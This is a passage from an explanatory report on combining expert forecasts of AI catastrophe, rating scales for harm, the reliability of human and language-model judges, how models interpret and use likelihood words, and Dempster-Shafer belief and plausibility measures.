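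The base rate also matters when an analyst combines evidence. In an example from *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026), two experts start from the same base rate of 80%, or odds of 4, and each finds separate evidence that doubles the odds to 8. The correct combined odds are 4 × 2 × 2 = 16, or 94.1%. Multiplying the experts' final odds gives 64, or 98.5%, which is too high because it counts the base rate twice.

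These corrections need a base rate, and AI catastrophe has no agreed one. Neyman reports that doubling the distance between the average log odds and the starting point has worked well on real-world forecasts. Applied to the five forecasters, whose geometric mean is 1.0%, the same doubling gives:

| Assumed base rate | Combined forecast after extremizing |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.09% |
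| 1% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 0.01% | 51% |

An analyst could get almost any answer from the same five forecasts by choosing the base rate. The lowest base rate produces the highest risk estimate. Someone who starts from 0.01% has to treat a pooled forecast of 1% as a sign of strong evidence for catastrophe, and doubling that evidence raises the forecast above 50%.

Experts on AI may have too little private information to justify extremizing. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017) show in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* that the average should be extremized less when experts have information in common, and sometimes should even be moved back towards the base rate. They note that experts often have similar models or training. AI researchers read many of the same papers, and the tournament's participants spent months exchanging arguments.

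*Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* points out that the analyst is also free to choose how far to push the combined forecast toward 0% or 100%. For ordinary questions, the analyst can check what would have worked on the same people's past forecasts, though it may not work as well on future ones. For AI catastrophe, there are no past outcomes to check against.

### Combining ratings and words on a scale

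Strictly speaking, ordinal answers can be combined only by taking the median or the mode (the most common answer). The mode can be unrepresentative. If four of ten experts rate a risk 1, three rate it 4 and three rate it 5, the mode is 1 even though most of them rated it 4 or higher. The median is 4. When an even-sized panel's two middle answers differ, say 3 and 4, a median of 3.5 has no clear meaning, so it is better to report both middle answers.

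Researchers who average ordinal ratings can reverse a comparison between two groups just by renumbering the categories. Suppose two panels of five people each rate the same risk in five categories. If one organisation numbers the categories 1 to 5 and another numbers them 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, the two organisations could disagree about which panel's average is higher.

| | Category each person chose | Mean, numbered 1 to 5 | Mean, numbered 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 |
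|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 3rd, 3rd, 3rd, 4th, 4th | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| Panel B | 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 5th, 5th | 3.2 | 7.8 |

Panel A has the higher average level of worry under one numbering and panel B under the other, even though the answers and the order of the categories are the same. The median is the third category for both panels, whatever the numbering. Renumbering the categories in the same order can't reverse a comparison of medians, but the medians also don't show that two members of panel B chose the top category and nobody in panel A did.

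The dispute between the mean and the geometric mean of odds is a version of the same problem. Dietrich and List give the example of earthquakes: if the choice between an ordinary and a logarithmic scale of severity were arbitrary, an average of experts' estimates would have no meaning apart from the scale. Temperatures are different, because averaging in Celsius and converting to Fahrenheit gives the same result as converting first. But for the five forecasters, averaging percentages and averaging log odds give results that differ by a factor of twelve. With probabilities, though, unlike with ratings, there are reasons to prefer one scale to the other.

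Some panels aim for consensus and need a rule for when they have reached it. One rule requires at least 90% of ratings to be within one point of the median. This rule doesn't require calculating a mean, but it still treats a one-point difference as small. On the severity scale in MIT's Delphi study, level 3 means 1 to 99 casualties and level 5 means more than a million deaths. If 45% of a panel chose level 3, 10% chose level 4 and 45% chose level 5, the median would be 4 and every rating would be within one point of it, so the panel would count as having reached consensus. The number of categories also matters, because on a three-point scale every panel with a median of 2 passes.

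### When two people say "likely"

Readers also combine judgments themselves, and they do it differently with words and numbers. Mislavsky and Gaertig (2022), in *Combining Probability Forecasts*, ran eight studies with 7,334 participants. When two advisers both gave a forecast of 60%, people typically stayed at about 60%. When both advisers called the event "likely", people were more inclined to conclude that it was "very likely". Mislavsky and Gaertig call this counting, because people treat each forecast as a further reason for confidence. Teigen and colleagues (2022), in *Combining verbal forecasts*, found the same effect for unlikely events, where two forecasts of "rather unlikely" led people towards "quite unlikely".

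Counting is right when the advisers have separate evidence that points the same way, like the experts who saw different coin flips. Dempster's rule, a formula for combining bodies of evidence, similarly requires separate evidence. But counting is an error when the advisers rely on the same evidence. If two agencies read the same company's report and both conclude that an AI-enabled cyberattack is "likely", a reader who moves to "very likely" has counted one report twice.

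Strueder and Windschitl (2024), in *Combining Forecasts From Advisors*, tested whether people can tell the difference. In their first study, 241 people judged a tennis pair's chance of winning from two scouts' identical forecasts. Either both scouts had watched both players, or each had watched a different one. People gave an estimate on a nine-point scale after one forecast and could revise it after the other. The table shows how far, on average, their estimates moved towards the nearer end of the scale.

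| Comparison | Average move |
|---|---|
| Scouts had separate evidence | 0.38 |
| Scouts had the same evidence | 0.22 |
| Forecasts in words | 0.45 |
| Forecasts in numbers | 0.15 |

People responded to whether the evidence was separate, but the format made a bigger difference. Words pushed estimates further whether or not the evidence was separate, and did not make people any better at noticing when counting was justified. Earlier studies, most of which used numbers, had found that people often ignore the source of the evidence, but this experiment made it unusually obvious.

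Chicago Booth's *More People Will Buy Insurance If You Reframe the Odds* reports that Mislavsky and Gaertig tested several explanations and found no strong evidence for any one of them. The direction of the phrases may play a part, since hearing "likely" twice may focus people even more on the event happening. There is also no obvious way to average two words, as people know how to do with two numbers.

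For rare events, counting likelihood words can even shift a reader's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose a type of disaster has a base rate of 5%, and two experts with separate evidence each put the chance at 20% and call it "unlikely". Both experts' evidence makes the disaster more likely than the base rate. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 4.75, so together they raise the chance to 54%. A reader who counts two answers of "unlikely" will conclude that the disaster is very unlikely. Averaging the experts' numbers gives 20%, which is also too low but much closer.

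### What a single figure hides

A mean of 12.2% could come from the five forecasters or from five people who all said 12.2%. The five forecasters' estimates differ by up to a factor of 5,000, so learning who is right would be very useful.

A confidence interval for the mean doesn't show this kind of disagreement. Suppose half of a panel of 100 experts say 0% and the other half say 40%. The mean is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 16% to 24%, although nobody gave an answer near that range. The interval shows how precisely the survey estimates the mean, and it narrows as more people answer, even if they disagree as much as before. Grace and colleagues warn of this in their forecasts of when machines will outperform people at every task, where the interval was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because the sample was larger, not because researchers agreed more. The intervals that Saeri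 and colleagues give for the chance of catastrophe are also for the panel's means, so 16.9–26.4% for dangerous capabilities is not the range of the experts' opinions.

A graph of every answer, on a logarithmic scale with the zeros counted separately, would show whether a panel has one cluster of opinion or several. A short table can give much of the same information by listing the number of zeros, a few percentiles and the share of people above levels such as 1% and 10%. If researchers also publish the individual answers, readers can combine them using whichever rule they think is right.

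Individual answers can also show whether the same person sees both very good and very bad outcomes as possible. In the 2023 survey, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Yet 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones.

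## How do human raters and language models use these scales?

Besides forecasting what AI might do, people have to judge what AI systems already write. A chatbot produces too many answers for experts to assess, so developers pay people to rate samples, and researchers increasingly use other language models as raters. Both kinds of raters use the same kinds of scales as the experts and run into some of the same problems.

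### Rating how harmful an answer is

A harm-severity scale sorts answers into ordered levels. A simple one might use "none", "minor" (such as an insult) and "severe" (such as working instructions for a weapon). The scale is ordinal because it ranks the levels without defining how much worse one is than another.

Suppose two people rate the same 100 answers:

| | Second rater: none | Second rater: minor | Second rater: severe |
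|---|---|---|---|
| First rater: none | 72 | 6 | 2 |
| First rater: minor | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| First rater: severe | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The raters agree on 80 answers, but that number overstates their reliability. Each rater calls 80% of the answers harmless, so they would agree on about 66 even if they assigned their ratings at random. They agree on only four of the 12 answers that at least one of them calls severe.

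Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for as much agreement as random ratings would produce. Here it is (80 − 66.1)/(100 − 66.1), or 0.41. Kappa treats all disagreements as equally bad, while weighted kappa penalizes large ones more:

weighted kappa = 1 − (actual disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The penalty for a disagreement is commonly the square of the number of levels between the two ratings. The raters are one level apart on 16 answers, for a penalty of 1 each, and two levels apart on four answers, for a penalty of 4 each. The average penalty is 0.32 per answer. Random ratings in the same proportions would average 0.72, so weighted kappa is 1 − 0.32/0.72, or 0.56.

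Squaring the gaps assumes that the levels are equally far apart. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that also works with more than two raters and with missing ratings. Its ordinal version instead treats two levels as further apart the more ratings there are in and between them. In this example alpha is 0.53, and the step from "none" to "minor" counts as 4.6 times as large as the step from "minor" to "severe" because so many answers are harmless. Alpha therefore hardly penalizes a rater who mistakes severe harm for minor harm, which may be the mistake a safety team most wants to avoid. It helps to publish the full table of ratings, or at least the agreement on the top level.

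Even raters with similar backgrounds disagree a lot. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve graduate students score 150 items, 25 from each of six collections. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when all raters agree on every item and falls as their differences grow relative to the differences between items. On a scale from 0 to 5, the students' average scores had a reliability of 0.95 for hate-speech items and 0.90 for open-ended chatbot answers.

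Those figures are for the average of twelve people. Under the same statistical model, one student's score has a reliability of only about 0.63 on the hate-speech items and about 0.43 on the chatbot answers. A company that has one person rate each answer should expect much noisier ratings than the panel's 0.95 suggests. A more varied group would probably disagree more, and some of that disagreement would come from different values rather than carelessness.

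### Severity and the probability of harm

A harm score between 0 and 1 may be the share of raters who called something harmful, which is easily mistaken for a measure of severity. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026) uses a well-known collection of comments from news sites. Up to ten people rated each comment as "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" or "not toxic", and the comment's score is the share who chose either of the first two.

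| Ten people's ratings | Score |
|---|---|
| All ten say "toxic" | 1.0 |
| Five say "very toxic", five say "not toxic" | 0.5 |

The first comment has the higher score, although nobody thought it was very toxic. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen rater would object to the comment. A filter that removes comments scoring above 0.7 would delete the first comment and keep the second, which half of the raters found very toxic.

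Neither number is the probability that a text will cause harm. Instructions for making a poison may deserve the highest severity rating, but they will hurt nobody if they don't work or nobody follows them.

Raters could spread probabilities over the severity levels, as the experts did in MIT's Delphi study. Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of minor harm and a 10% chance of none, while another has a 3% chance of severe harm and a 97% chance of none. A rater who has to pick the most likely level will call the first "minor" and the second "none". But if severe harm is 100 times as bad as minor harm, the second answer has more than three times the expected harm.

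### Language models as judges

A language-model judge is given a text, instructions and a scale, and writes a score. On some tasks its scores are close to people's. Li and colleagues also gave their 150 items to six language models. For the hate-speech items, agreement between the models' and the students' average scores was 0.86 on the 0–5 scale, where 1 is perfect. For open-ended chatbot answers, it was only 0.52.

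Some judges use only a small part of the scale. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), models graded solutions to research-level mathematics problems on a scale from 1 to 10. Two of OpenAI's open models used most of the scale, but two Qwen models gave mostly scores near 10, which made it hard to tell good solutions from bad ones. Similarly, a harm judge that gives mostly low scores might give 1 to both a mild insult and a serious threat.

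*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compares language-model judges with human workers. One Llama model gave nearly constant scores. More generally, the judges' average scores rose less than the workers' ratings did from the bottom of the scale to the top. Some of this is expected, because when two sets of ratings match imperfectly, the average of one usually varies less across the levels of the other. But this effect can't explain the substantial differences in how high the judges' scores were overall.

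A judge can put answers in a sensible order even if its scores are too high or too low. The mathematics study tried two other versions of the instructions on the OpenAI models. The scores changed, but the rankings of the solutions stayed similar, with correlations above 0.9. Such a judge may be good enough to pick the more harmful of two answers, but unreliable for a rule like "block everything rated 7 or higher".

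### What happens when the scale changes

Jo and colleagues tested how much a judge's scores depend on the scale. They had five models rate news sentences for political leaning, film reviews for sentiment and online comments for toxicity. Each model used 16 scales, which differed in three ways:

- **Range:** the scale had 3, 5, 11 or 21 points.
- **Format:** the model could use only whole numbers, or any number in the range.
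- **Sign:** the scale either included negative numbers, as in −2 to +2, or did not.

They converted all the scores to a range from 0 to 1, then compared pairs of scales that differed in only one of these ways. On average, changing the scale moved a text's score by about 0.10. It also moved about 20% of texts from one third of the range to another, for example from "not toxic" to "moderately toxic".

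Some of this is unavoidable when a judge can use only whole numbers. A comment's score of 6 on a scale from 0 to 20 converts to 0.30, which counts as "not toxic". On a scale from 1 to 3, the nearest score is 2, which converts to 0.50 and counts as "moderately toxic".

Toxicity ratings changed the most, especially when the scale gained or lost its negative numbers. Unlike sentiment, which runs from negative to positive, toxicity runs from none to a lot, so it is unclear what a toxicity of −2 would mean. Negative numbers also affect people's ratings. In 1991 Norbert Schwarz and colleagues gave some people a scale from 0 to 10 and others a scale from −5 to +5, with the same verbal labels at the ends. People chose the lower half less often when it had negative numbers, because they took these to mean the opposite of a quality instead of its absence.

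More detailed instructions did not make the models' scores more stable. Jo and colleagues tried a rubric that split each topic into several aspects, which the model scored before giving a final score. More reasoning did help some of the open models. The main results come from models at their lowest reasoning setting, so models that reason for longer may be less sensitive to the scale.

Renumbering a scale can change the scores even when the rest of the instructions stay the same. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) compares a standard five-point scale with several other sets of numbers, converting all scores to a range from 0 to 100. Changing the numbers moved 14.2% of scores by more than 10 points and 5.7% by more than 20. One shifted range lowered the average score on Arena-Hard, a test of AI systems' answers, by 7.5 points. A company could therefore report that its chatbot had become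 safer when only the numbers on its scale had changed.

Li and colleagues looked for the scale on which models agree best with people. The students and the models both used all three scales. The agreement figures are intraclass correlations between the two groups' average scores.

| Scale | Agreement on all items | Agreement on hate speech | Average gap, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
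| 0–5 | 0.853 | 0.862 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 0.832 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 0.834 | 11.5% |

The shortest scale did best overall, but its lead over 0–100 is small for a test with 150 items. Agreement on open-ended chatbot answers was highest on the 0–10 scale, and two of the six models matched people best on the 0–100 scale, one of them by a tiny margin. People and models could use fractions on all three scales, so the experiment tested the effect of the scales' endpoints and doesn't show that five or six categories are better than a hundred.

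When a model rated the same items on all three scales, its scores were very consistent for hate speech (0.95 on average) but much less so for open-ended answers (0.74). Two teams' scores for open-ended answers are therefore hard to compare if they used different scales, even if they used the same model.

### Averaging over a model's probabilities

Researchers can get more information from a judge by looking at the probabilities behind its score. A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next piece of text. If it is about to write a score from 1 to 5, each of those digits has a probability. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) uses these to calculate an average:

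score = p(1) × 1 + p(2) × 2 + ... + p(5) × 5

For two chatbot answers on a harm scale, the probabilities might be:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 5% | 15% | 35% | 40% | 5% | 3.25 |
| Answer B | 5% | 5% | 15% | 40% | 35% | 3.95 |

A judge that writes its most likely score will give both answers a 4. The averages show that it leans towards a lower score for A and a higher one for B. Averages are especially useful when a judge gives most texts the same score.

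*JudgeMoE* (2026) reports how much this helps in a system that combines judges' outputs. The mean rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match in order, was 0.26 with the written scores alone, 0.31 with the probability-weighted averages alone, and 0.37 with both. Adding more details of the probabilities raised it only to 0.38, a gain that could easily be due to chance. Averaging clearly helps here, but even the highest correlation is low.

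Like other averaged ratings, the average also assumes that the steps between scores are equal. For a safety team, the more important difference between the two answers may be that the top score has a probability of 35% for B and only 5% for A. These are the probabilities that the judge will write "5", not that the answer will cause severe harm.

When a service doesn't provide a model's probabilities for each digit, as some don't, researchers can approximate the average by asking for a score many times. The mathematics study did this, averaging 64 scores for each solution.

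### How models interpret likelihood words

Language models also have to interpret likelihood words, such as when they summarise an expert's report on AI risk. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* tested 19 models on 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain". Each model gave each expression a number from 0 to 100, ten times with no explanation and ten times with a short explanation. The researchers compared the answers with the human averages that Mosteller and Youtz had collected.

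On average, the models put the words in the same order as people and gave similar numbers. The biggest difference was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% on average and people at 37%. The models also disagreed with each other most about this word.

The models usually gave somewhat higher numbers than people for both positive and negative words. The gap was about two percentage points larger for negative words such as "unlikely", but with only 19 models this could be due to chance. If a model calls an AI accident "unlikely", a reader may imagine a slightly lower probability than the model would give. The human averages come from studies published by 1990, so part of the difference could reflect changes in how people use the words.

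The models' numbers for opposite words also came closer to adding up to 100%:

| Pair of words | Total for people | Total for models |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely and very likely | 93% | 96% |
| Improbable and probable | 84% | 91% |
| Unlikely and likely | 85% | 96% |

When the models had to explain their answers, each model's numbers usually became more consistent, but the models differed more from one another. The explanations also revealed some strange mistakes. GPT-5.4 nano, a very small model, once gave "impossible" a 90% chance. Another small model gave "almost certain" a 1% chance, because it was judging how likely anyone was to type the text of the question.

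The researchers also tested whether models convert consistently between numbers and words. They gave a model a number, asked for a matching word, and then separately asked what number the word meant. GPT-5.5 did best, with an average error of 4.5 percentage points. Answering "50%" every time would give an average error of about 25 points, and four small models did worse than that.

An error of 4.5 points hardly matters for a forecast of 60%, but it would be larger than a 3% estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. The errors could be smaller near zero. But the test used only whole-number percentages, so it can't show whether a model would use different words for one in a thousand and one in a million.

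Earlier models differed more clearly from people on some common words. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) found that GPT-3.5's numbers differed significantly from people's for 11 of 17 expressions, and GPT-4's for 12. GPT-4's median differed from people's by 15 percentage points for "likely" and 10 for "unlikely", but was the same for "almost certain" and "about even". The language of the prompt could make an even larger difference, as asking about "we doubt" in Chinese instead of English moved the median by 65 points for GPT-3.5 and 40 for GPT-4.

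### When a model's own opinion gets in the way

A model may also confuse a speaker's uncertainty with its own. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) gave people and ten models sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asked how likely Sonia thought rain was. Nobody could know whether it would rain, so the answer depended only on the word "unlikely". Seven of the ten models matched the most common human answers better than the average person did.

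The researchers then replaced these statements with simple facts and falsehoods. If Maria believes it is "likely" that the capital of Peru is Lima, her "likely" should mean the same whether or not she is right. But the six best models gave numbers averaging 7 percentage points lower when the statement was false. The gap was especially large for "possible", where it reached 49.5 points. People showed a much smaller gap.

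This can affect what readers learn about a scientific finding. The researchers asked ChatGPT to write headlines for two almost identical passages, each about scientists who thought a claim was "probable". For the claim that humans are the main cause of climate change, ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" it. For the claim that early vaccination raises the risk of autism, it wrote that a study "suggests" a "possible link".

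A cautious headline about vaccines and autism may do less harm, but it misstates how sure the imaginary scientists were. Similarly, a model might weaken a researcher's "probable" in a summary if it rates AI extinction as absurd, or strengthen the word if it rates extinction as plausible. The experiment used models from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may be better at separating their own estimate from the speaker's.

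### Confident words and wrong answers

A model can interpret "very likely" as people do and still use the phrase for answers that are not very likely to be right. In March 2025, the *Columbia Journalism Review* tested whether chatbots could identify news articles from short excerpts. Ulmer and colleagues report that ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time but used cautious phrases such as "it's possible" in only 7.5% of its answers. In their own analysis of five commercial models, calibration errors reached 44%.

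*"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* estimates what a model's likelihood words are worth in practice. The researchers had models answer questions using such words, checked the answers, and calculated the number for each word that best predicted whether an answer was right. These are some of the results for GPT-4o on science questions:

| Phrase | Value fitted to GPT-4o's answers | Average human reading |
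|---|---|---|
| Sure | 84% | 83% |
| I think | 71% | 63% |
| Almost certain | 68% | 92% |
| Very likely | 36% | 85% |
| Likely | 0% | 66% |

A person who saw GPT-4o call an answer "very likely" would trust it far too much. The fitted values in the table, such as 36% for "very likely", reflect how often GPT-4o is right when it uses each phrase, which also depends on the questions. They don't show what GPT-4o takes the phrases to mean. When *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* asked models, including GPT-4o, what probabilities such phrases mean, their numbers were mostly close to people's. The fitted values for rarely used phrases are unstable, and 0% for "likely" is too extreme to take literally.

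### The probabilities that models give

Asking for a percentage removes the ambiguity of words but doesn't make a model well calibrated. Miao Xiong and colleagues found in 2024 that when models state their confidence as a number, it is mostly between 80% and 100% and usually a multiple of 5.

Models can instead be cautious when forecasting real events. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) asked four models for the probability of 100 events whose outcomes became known only after the models' training data ended, such as whether the company X would declare bankruptcy in 2024. With the simplest instructions, forecasts were on average about 13 percentage points from 50%.

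The four models' average Brier scores ranged from 0.208 to 0.227, only slightly better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. The models date from 2024, so these scores don't show how well current models forecast.

The study also tested 37 changes to the instructions, and none produced a statistically significant improvement in accuracy. Asking the models to think about frequencies or to start from a base rate came closest. Two changes made the forecasts significantly worse, and one of these told the models to use Bayesian reasoning, a formal method of updating probabilities with new evidence. It led to bolder forecasts, about 20 points from 50% on average, but more of that boldness was misplaced. Every version asked for a percentage, so the results don't cover words, bins or the 1-in-X format.

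Changing the answer format may improve calibration. In 2023, Katherine Tian and colleagues asked GPT-4 for either one answer with a probability or four possible answers with a probability for each. Asking for four answers reduced calibration error on two sets of quiz questions but increased it on a third.

### One percentage or five estimates

*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) compared two ways of asking for the probability of a single statement. Models read a short description of a scene and judged whether a statement about it was true. In separate conversations, they judged the same statement with an extra detail that should make it more or less likely. For example, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but less strongly if there is a water festival nearby.

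In one format, the model gave a single percentage. In the other, it gave five estimates with weights, and Jhang calculated the weighted average. The experiment covered 15 combinations of models and settings. In the results for six of them, an answer is "extreme" if it is at most 5% or at least 95%. "Movement" is the average number of percentage points by which the extra information moved the probability in the right direction.

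| Model | Extreme answers, one percentage | Extreme answers, five estimates | Movement, one percentage | Movement, five estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.6% | 4.3% | 18.6 | 10.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 42.0% | 4.9% | 20.0 | 6.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.2% | 14.4% | 25.3 | 22.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 14.4% | 4.2% | 17.6 | 15.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24.0% | 17.5% | 22.0 | 22.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (high effort) | 32.3% | 23.3% | 28.3 | 24.6 |

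Asking for five estimates reduced the number of extreme answers in all 15 cases. It also made the small models' answers respond much less to the extra information, but reduced the larger models' responsiveness little or not at all.

Answers aren't necessarily better because fewer of them are extreme. Nobody knows the true probabilities of Jhang's statements, only which way each piece of information should move them. Averaging also automatically pulls answers away from 0% and 100%. If a model gives equal weight to 99%, 97%, 95%, 90% and 80%, the average is about 92%, although most of its estimates are at least 95%. That improves the answer if the model was overconfident, but makes it worse if 99% was right.

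For rare disasters, the five-estimate format could raise the final probability considerably, because the highest estimates dominate the average, as they do when a panel of experts' estimates are averaged. If a model gives equal weight to 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 10%, the average is 3.2%, although the middle estimate is only 1%. Researchers who use this format for AI risk would need to publish all five estimates and their weights, not just the average.

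A language model can also give different answers to the same question. When Jhang asked a model the same question twice, requesting a single percentage each time, the two answers differed by an average of 9.6 percentage points for Qwen3-8B, 7.7 for OLMo-2-7B and 2.3 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Anyone who uses a language model in place of a human expert should therefore ask each question many times before attributing a difference to the format.

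None of these experiments asked models about AI catastrophe, so they can't show whether a model's estimate would change as much as the public's did, from 2% to 1 in 30 million. Researchers could test this cheaply by asking a model for the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, in the 1-in-X format and in labelled bins, with a hundred separate conversations for each. To avoid the problem with the public survey, they would have to vary the list of example events separately from the format. They would also have to check whether the model was repeating published survey results, such as the AI researchers' median of 5%, which may be in its training data.

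## Does a single probability claim more than anyone knows?

An expert can put a percentage on anything, including events about which she has almost no evidence. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not act on percentages for human extinction caused by AI. They accept that one-off events can have probabilities, and they don't mind academics or companies forecasting AI risk. Their argument is about what a government needs before it restricts people:

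1. A government that imposes costly rules, such as limits on releasing AI models openly, must be able to justify them to people who disagree.
2. A forecaster can persuade a sceptic only with past cases, a reliable model or a record of good forecasts.
3. AI extinction has no similar past cases.
4. Nobody has an accepted model of how likely it is.
5. A good record on other questions doesn't show skill at this one.
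6. A percentage for AI extinction is therefore a guess, and a guess can't justify the rules.

Forecasters call a set of similar past cases a reference class. A car insurer can use all drivers in a city or only those of a certain age, and the choice might change the estimated risk by 20%. For AI extinction, people have tried animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths. None of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They still give a reason to start with a low estimate, since most new technologies have not come close to killing everyone, but they can't settle whether the chance is 3% or 0.01%.

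A model can sometimes help estimate the probability of an event that has never happened, such as an asteroid wiping out humanity. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. The nearest equivalent for AI compares the computing power of machines with that of the human brain, but it doesn't address whether people would lose control of AI.

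Narayanan and Kapoor show how little a track record can prove by imagining two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, each forecaster would need about a hundred million forecasts before the better one was 95% likely to have the better logarithmic score. The number is so high partly because the two answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out and each would need roughly 100,000 forecasts. Only about 1,000 of those would be for events with a true chance below 1%, but nobody has 1,000 resolved questions that resemble AI extinction.

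The guesses also vary widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that such estimates are too high, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers. They set aside reasons why estimates might be too low, arguing that those who want restrictions have the burden of proof. A reader commented under their essay that uncertainty means the estimates could be too low as well as too high. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, but this prediction has no reference class either.

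### Probability and knowledge

The objection is strongest if a precise number implies precise knowledge, which the blogger Scott Alexander denies in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He asks for the chance of heads with a fair coin, a coin biased in an unknown direction, and an unknown process whose two outcomes someone has arbitrarily named heads and tails. The answer is 50% each time, although the person answering knows much more about the fair coin. Alexander argues that a probability describes how likely each outcome is, and that anyone who wants to know how much evidence is behind it can ask.

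Alexander wrote before Narayanan and Kapoor, who largely agree with him on the principle. Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), a later reply to them, accuses them of misunderstanding Bayesian epistemology, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief. This criticism misses much of their case, because a degree of belief can be meaningful and still be a poor reason to restrict what other people do.

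Alexander is less convincing about complete ignorance. He says that someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should answer 50%. But if the options are extinction by AI, extinction by something else and survival, an equal split gives extinction by AI only a third. *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Sentz and Ferson, 2002) describes a similar problem in engineering. One of three components has caused a failure. An expert gives a probability of 0.3 to the component she understands and knows nothing about the other two. Splitting the remaining 0.7 evenly gives each of them 0.35, although she knows nothing about them that would support such a precise figure.

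### Belief and Plausibility

One solution is to express ignorance as a separate number. Lohn (2026) recommends this for AI catastrophe in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. The method comes from Dempster-Shafer theory, which lets an expert assign weight to "one of these, but I don't know which".

Suppose someone has seen three sides of a six-sided die. One has a star and two are blank. Before the next roll, she could give three different figures for a star:

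- **Belief** is 1/6, because only one side certainly has a star.
- **Plausibility** is 4/6, because the star and the three unseen sides could all be stars.
- **Probability** is 1/3 on a natural estimate, because one of the three sides she has seen has a star.

Belief measures the evidence for an event. Plausibility is what remains after subtracting the evidence against it, and the gap between the two is ignorance. Lohn writes an expert's view of AI catastrophe as a triplet [C, N, I], where C is how certain she is of catastrophe, N is how certain she is that there will be none, and I is her ignorance. The three add up to 1. For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. The other figures follow from it:

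Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I = 1 − N

Probability = C/(C + N)

Two experts can have the same probability and very different triplets:

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Triplet | [0.25, 0.75, 0] | [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] |
| Belief | 25% | 0.1% |
| Plausibility | 25% | 99.7% |
| Probability | 25% | 25% |

Expert 1 and expert 2 both give catastrophe a 25% probability, but expert 1 thinks she knows everything relevant and expert 2 thinks she knows almost nothing. A government that hears from expert 2 might want to fund research, which would be pointless if expert 1 is right. The two probabilities match, however, only because the formula used to calculate them leaves out how much each expert doesn't know. If expert 2 split her ignorance evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe, her probability of catastrophe would be 49.9%.

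Lohn uses triplets to reinterpret a study in which a group of sceptics put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. The sceptics' triplet could be [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. The two groups would then agree on the evidence for catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it. Nobody asked the groups for triplets, so this is only a mathematical possibility. Lohn thinks their written arguments suggest they disagreed about both.

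Lohn would still ask experts for a probability, but would also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. These are good questions, but it is hard to see how an expert would turn her answers into numbers. She can count the sides of the die, but she has nothing to count with AI, so a figure like 0.001 for the evidence is no easier to justify than a probability. Lohn concedes that Belief and Plausibility are also attempts to quantify what nobody can know, and says the main aim is clearer thinking, not accuracy. These measures are also harder to check. Someone who answers [0, 0, 1] has a Belief of 0% and a Plausibility of 100%, so no outcome can prove her wrong.

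### Dempster's rule

Lohn also shows how to combine triplets. In one example, two experts put the chance of catastrophe at 15% and 20% and assign nothing to ignorance. An analyst considers each only 30% reliable, so he multiplies their figures by 0.3 and assigns the other 70% to ignorance. Expert A's triplet becomes [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and expert B's becomes [0.06, 0.24, 0.7].

Dempster's rule multiplies each number in A's triplet by each number in B's, then assigns each product to the outcomes compatible with both. A's number for catastrophe times B's number for ignorance counts towards catastrophe, while A's number for catastrophe times B's number for no catastrophe counts as conflict because no outcome is compatible with both.

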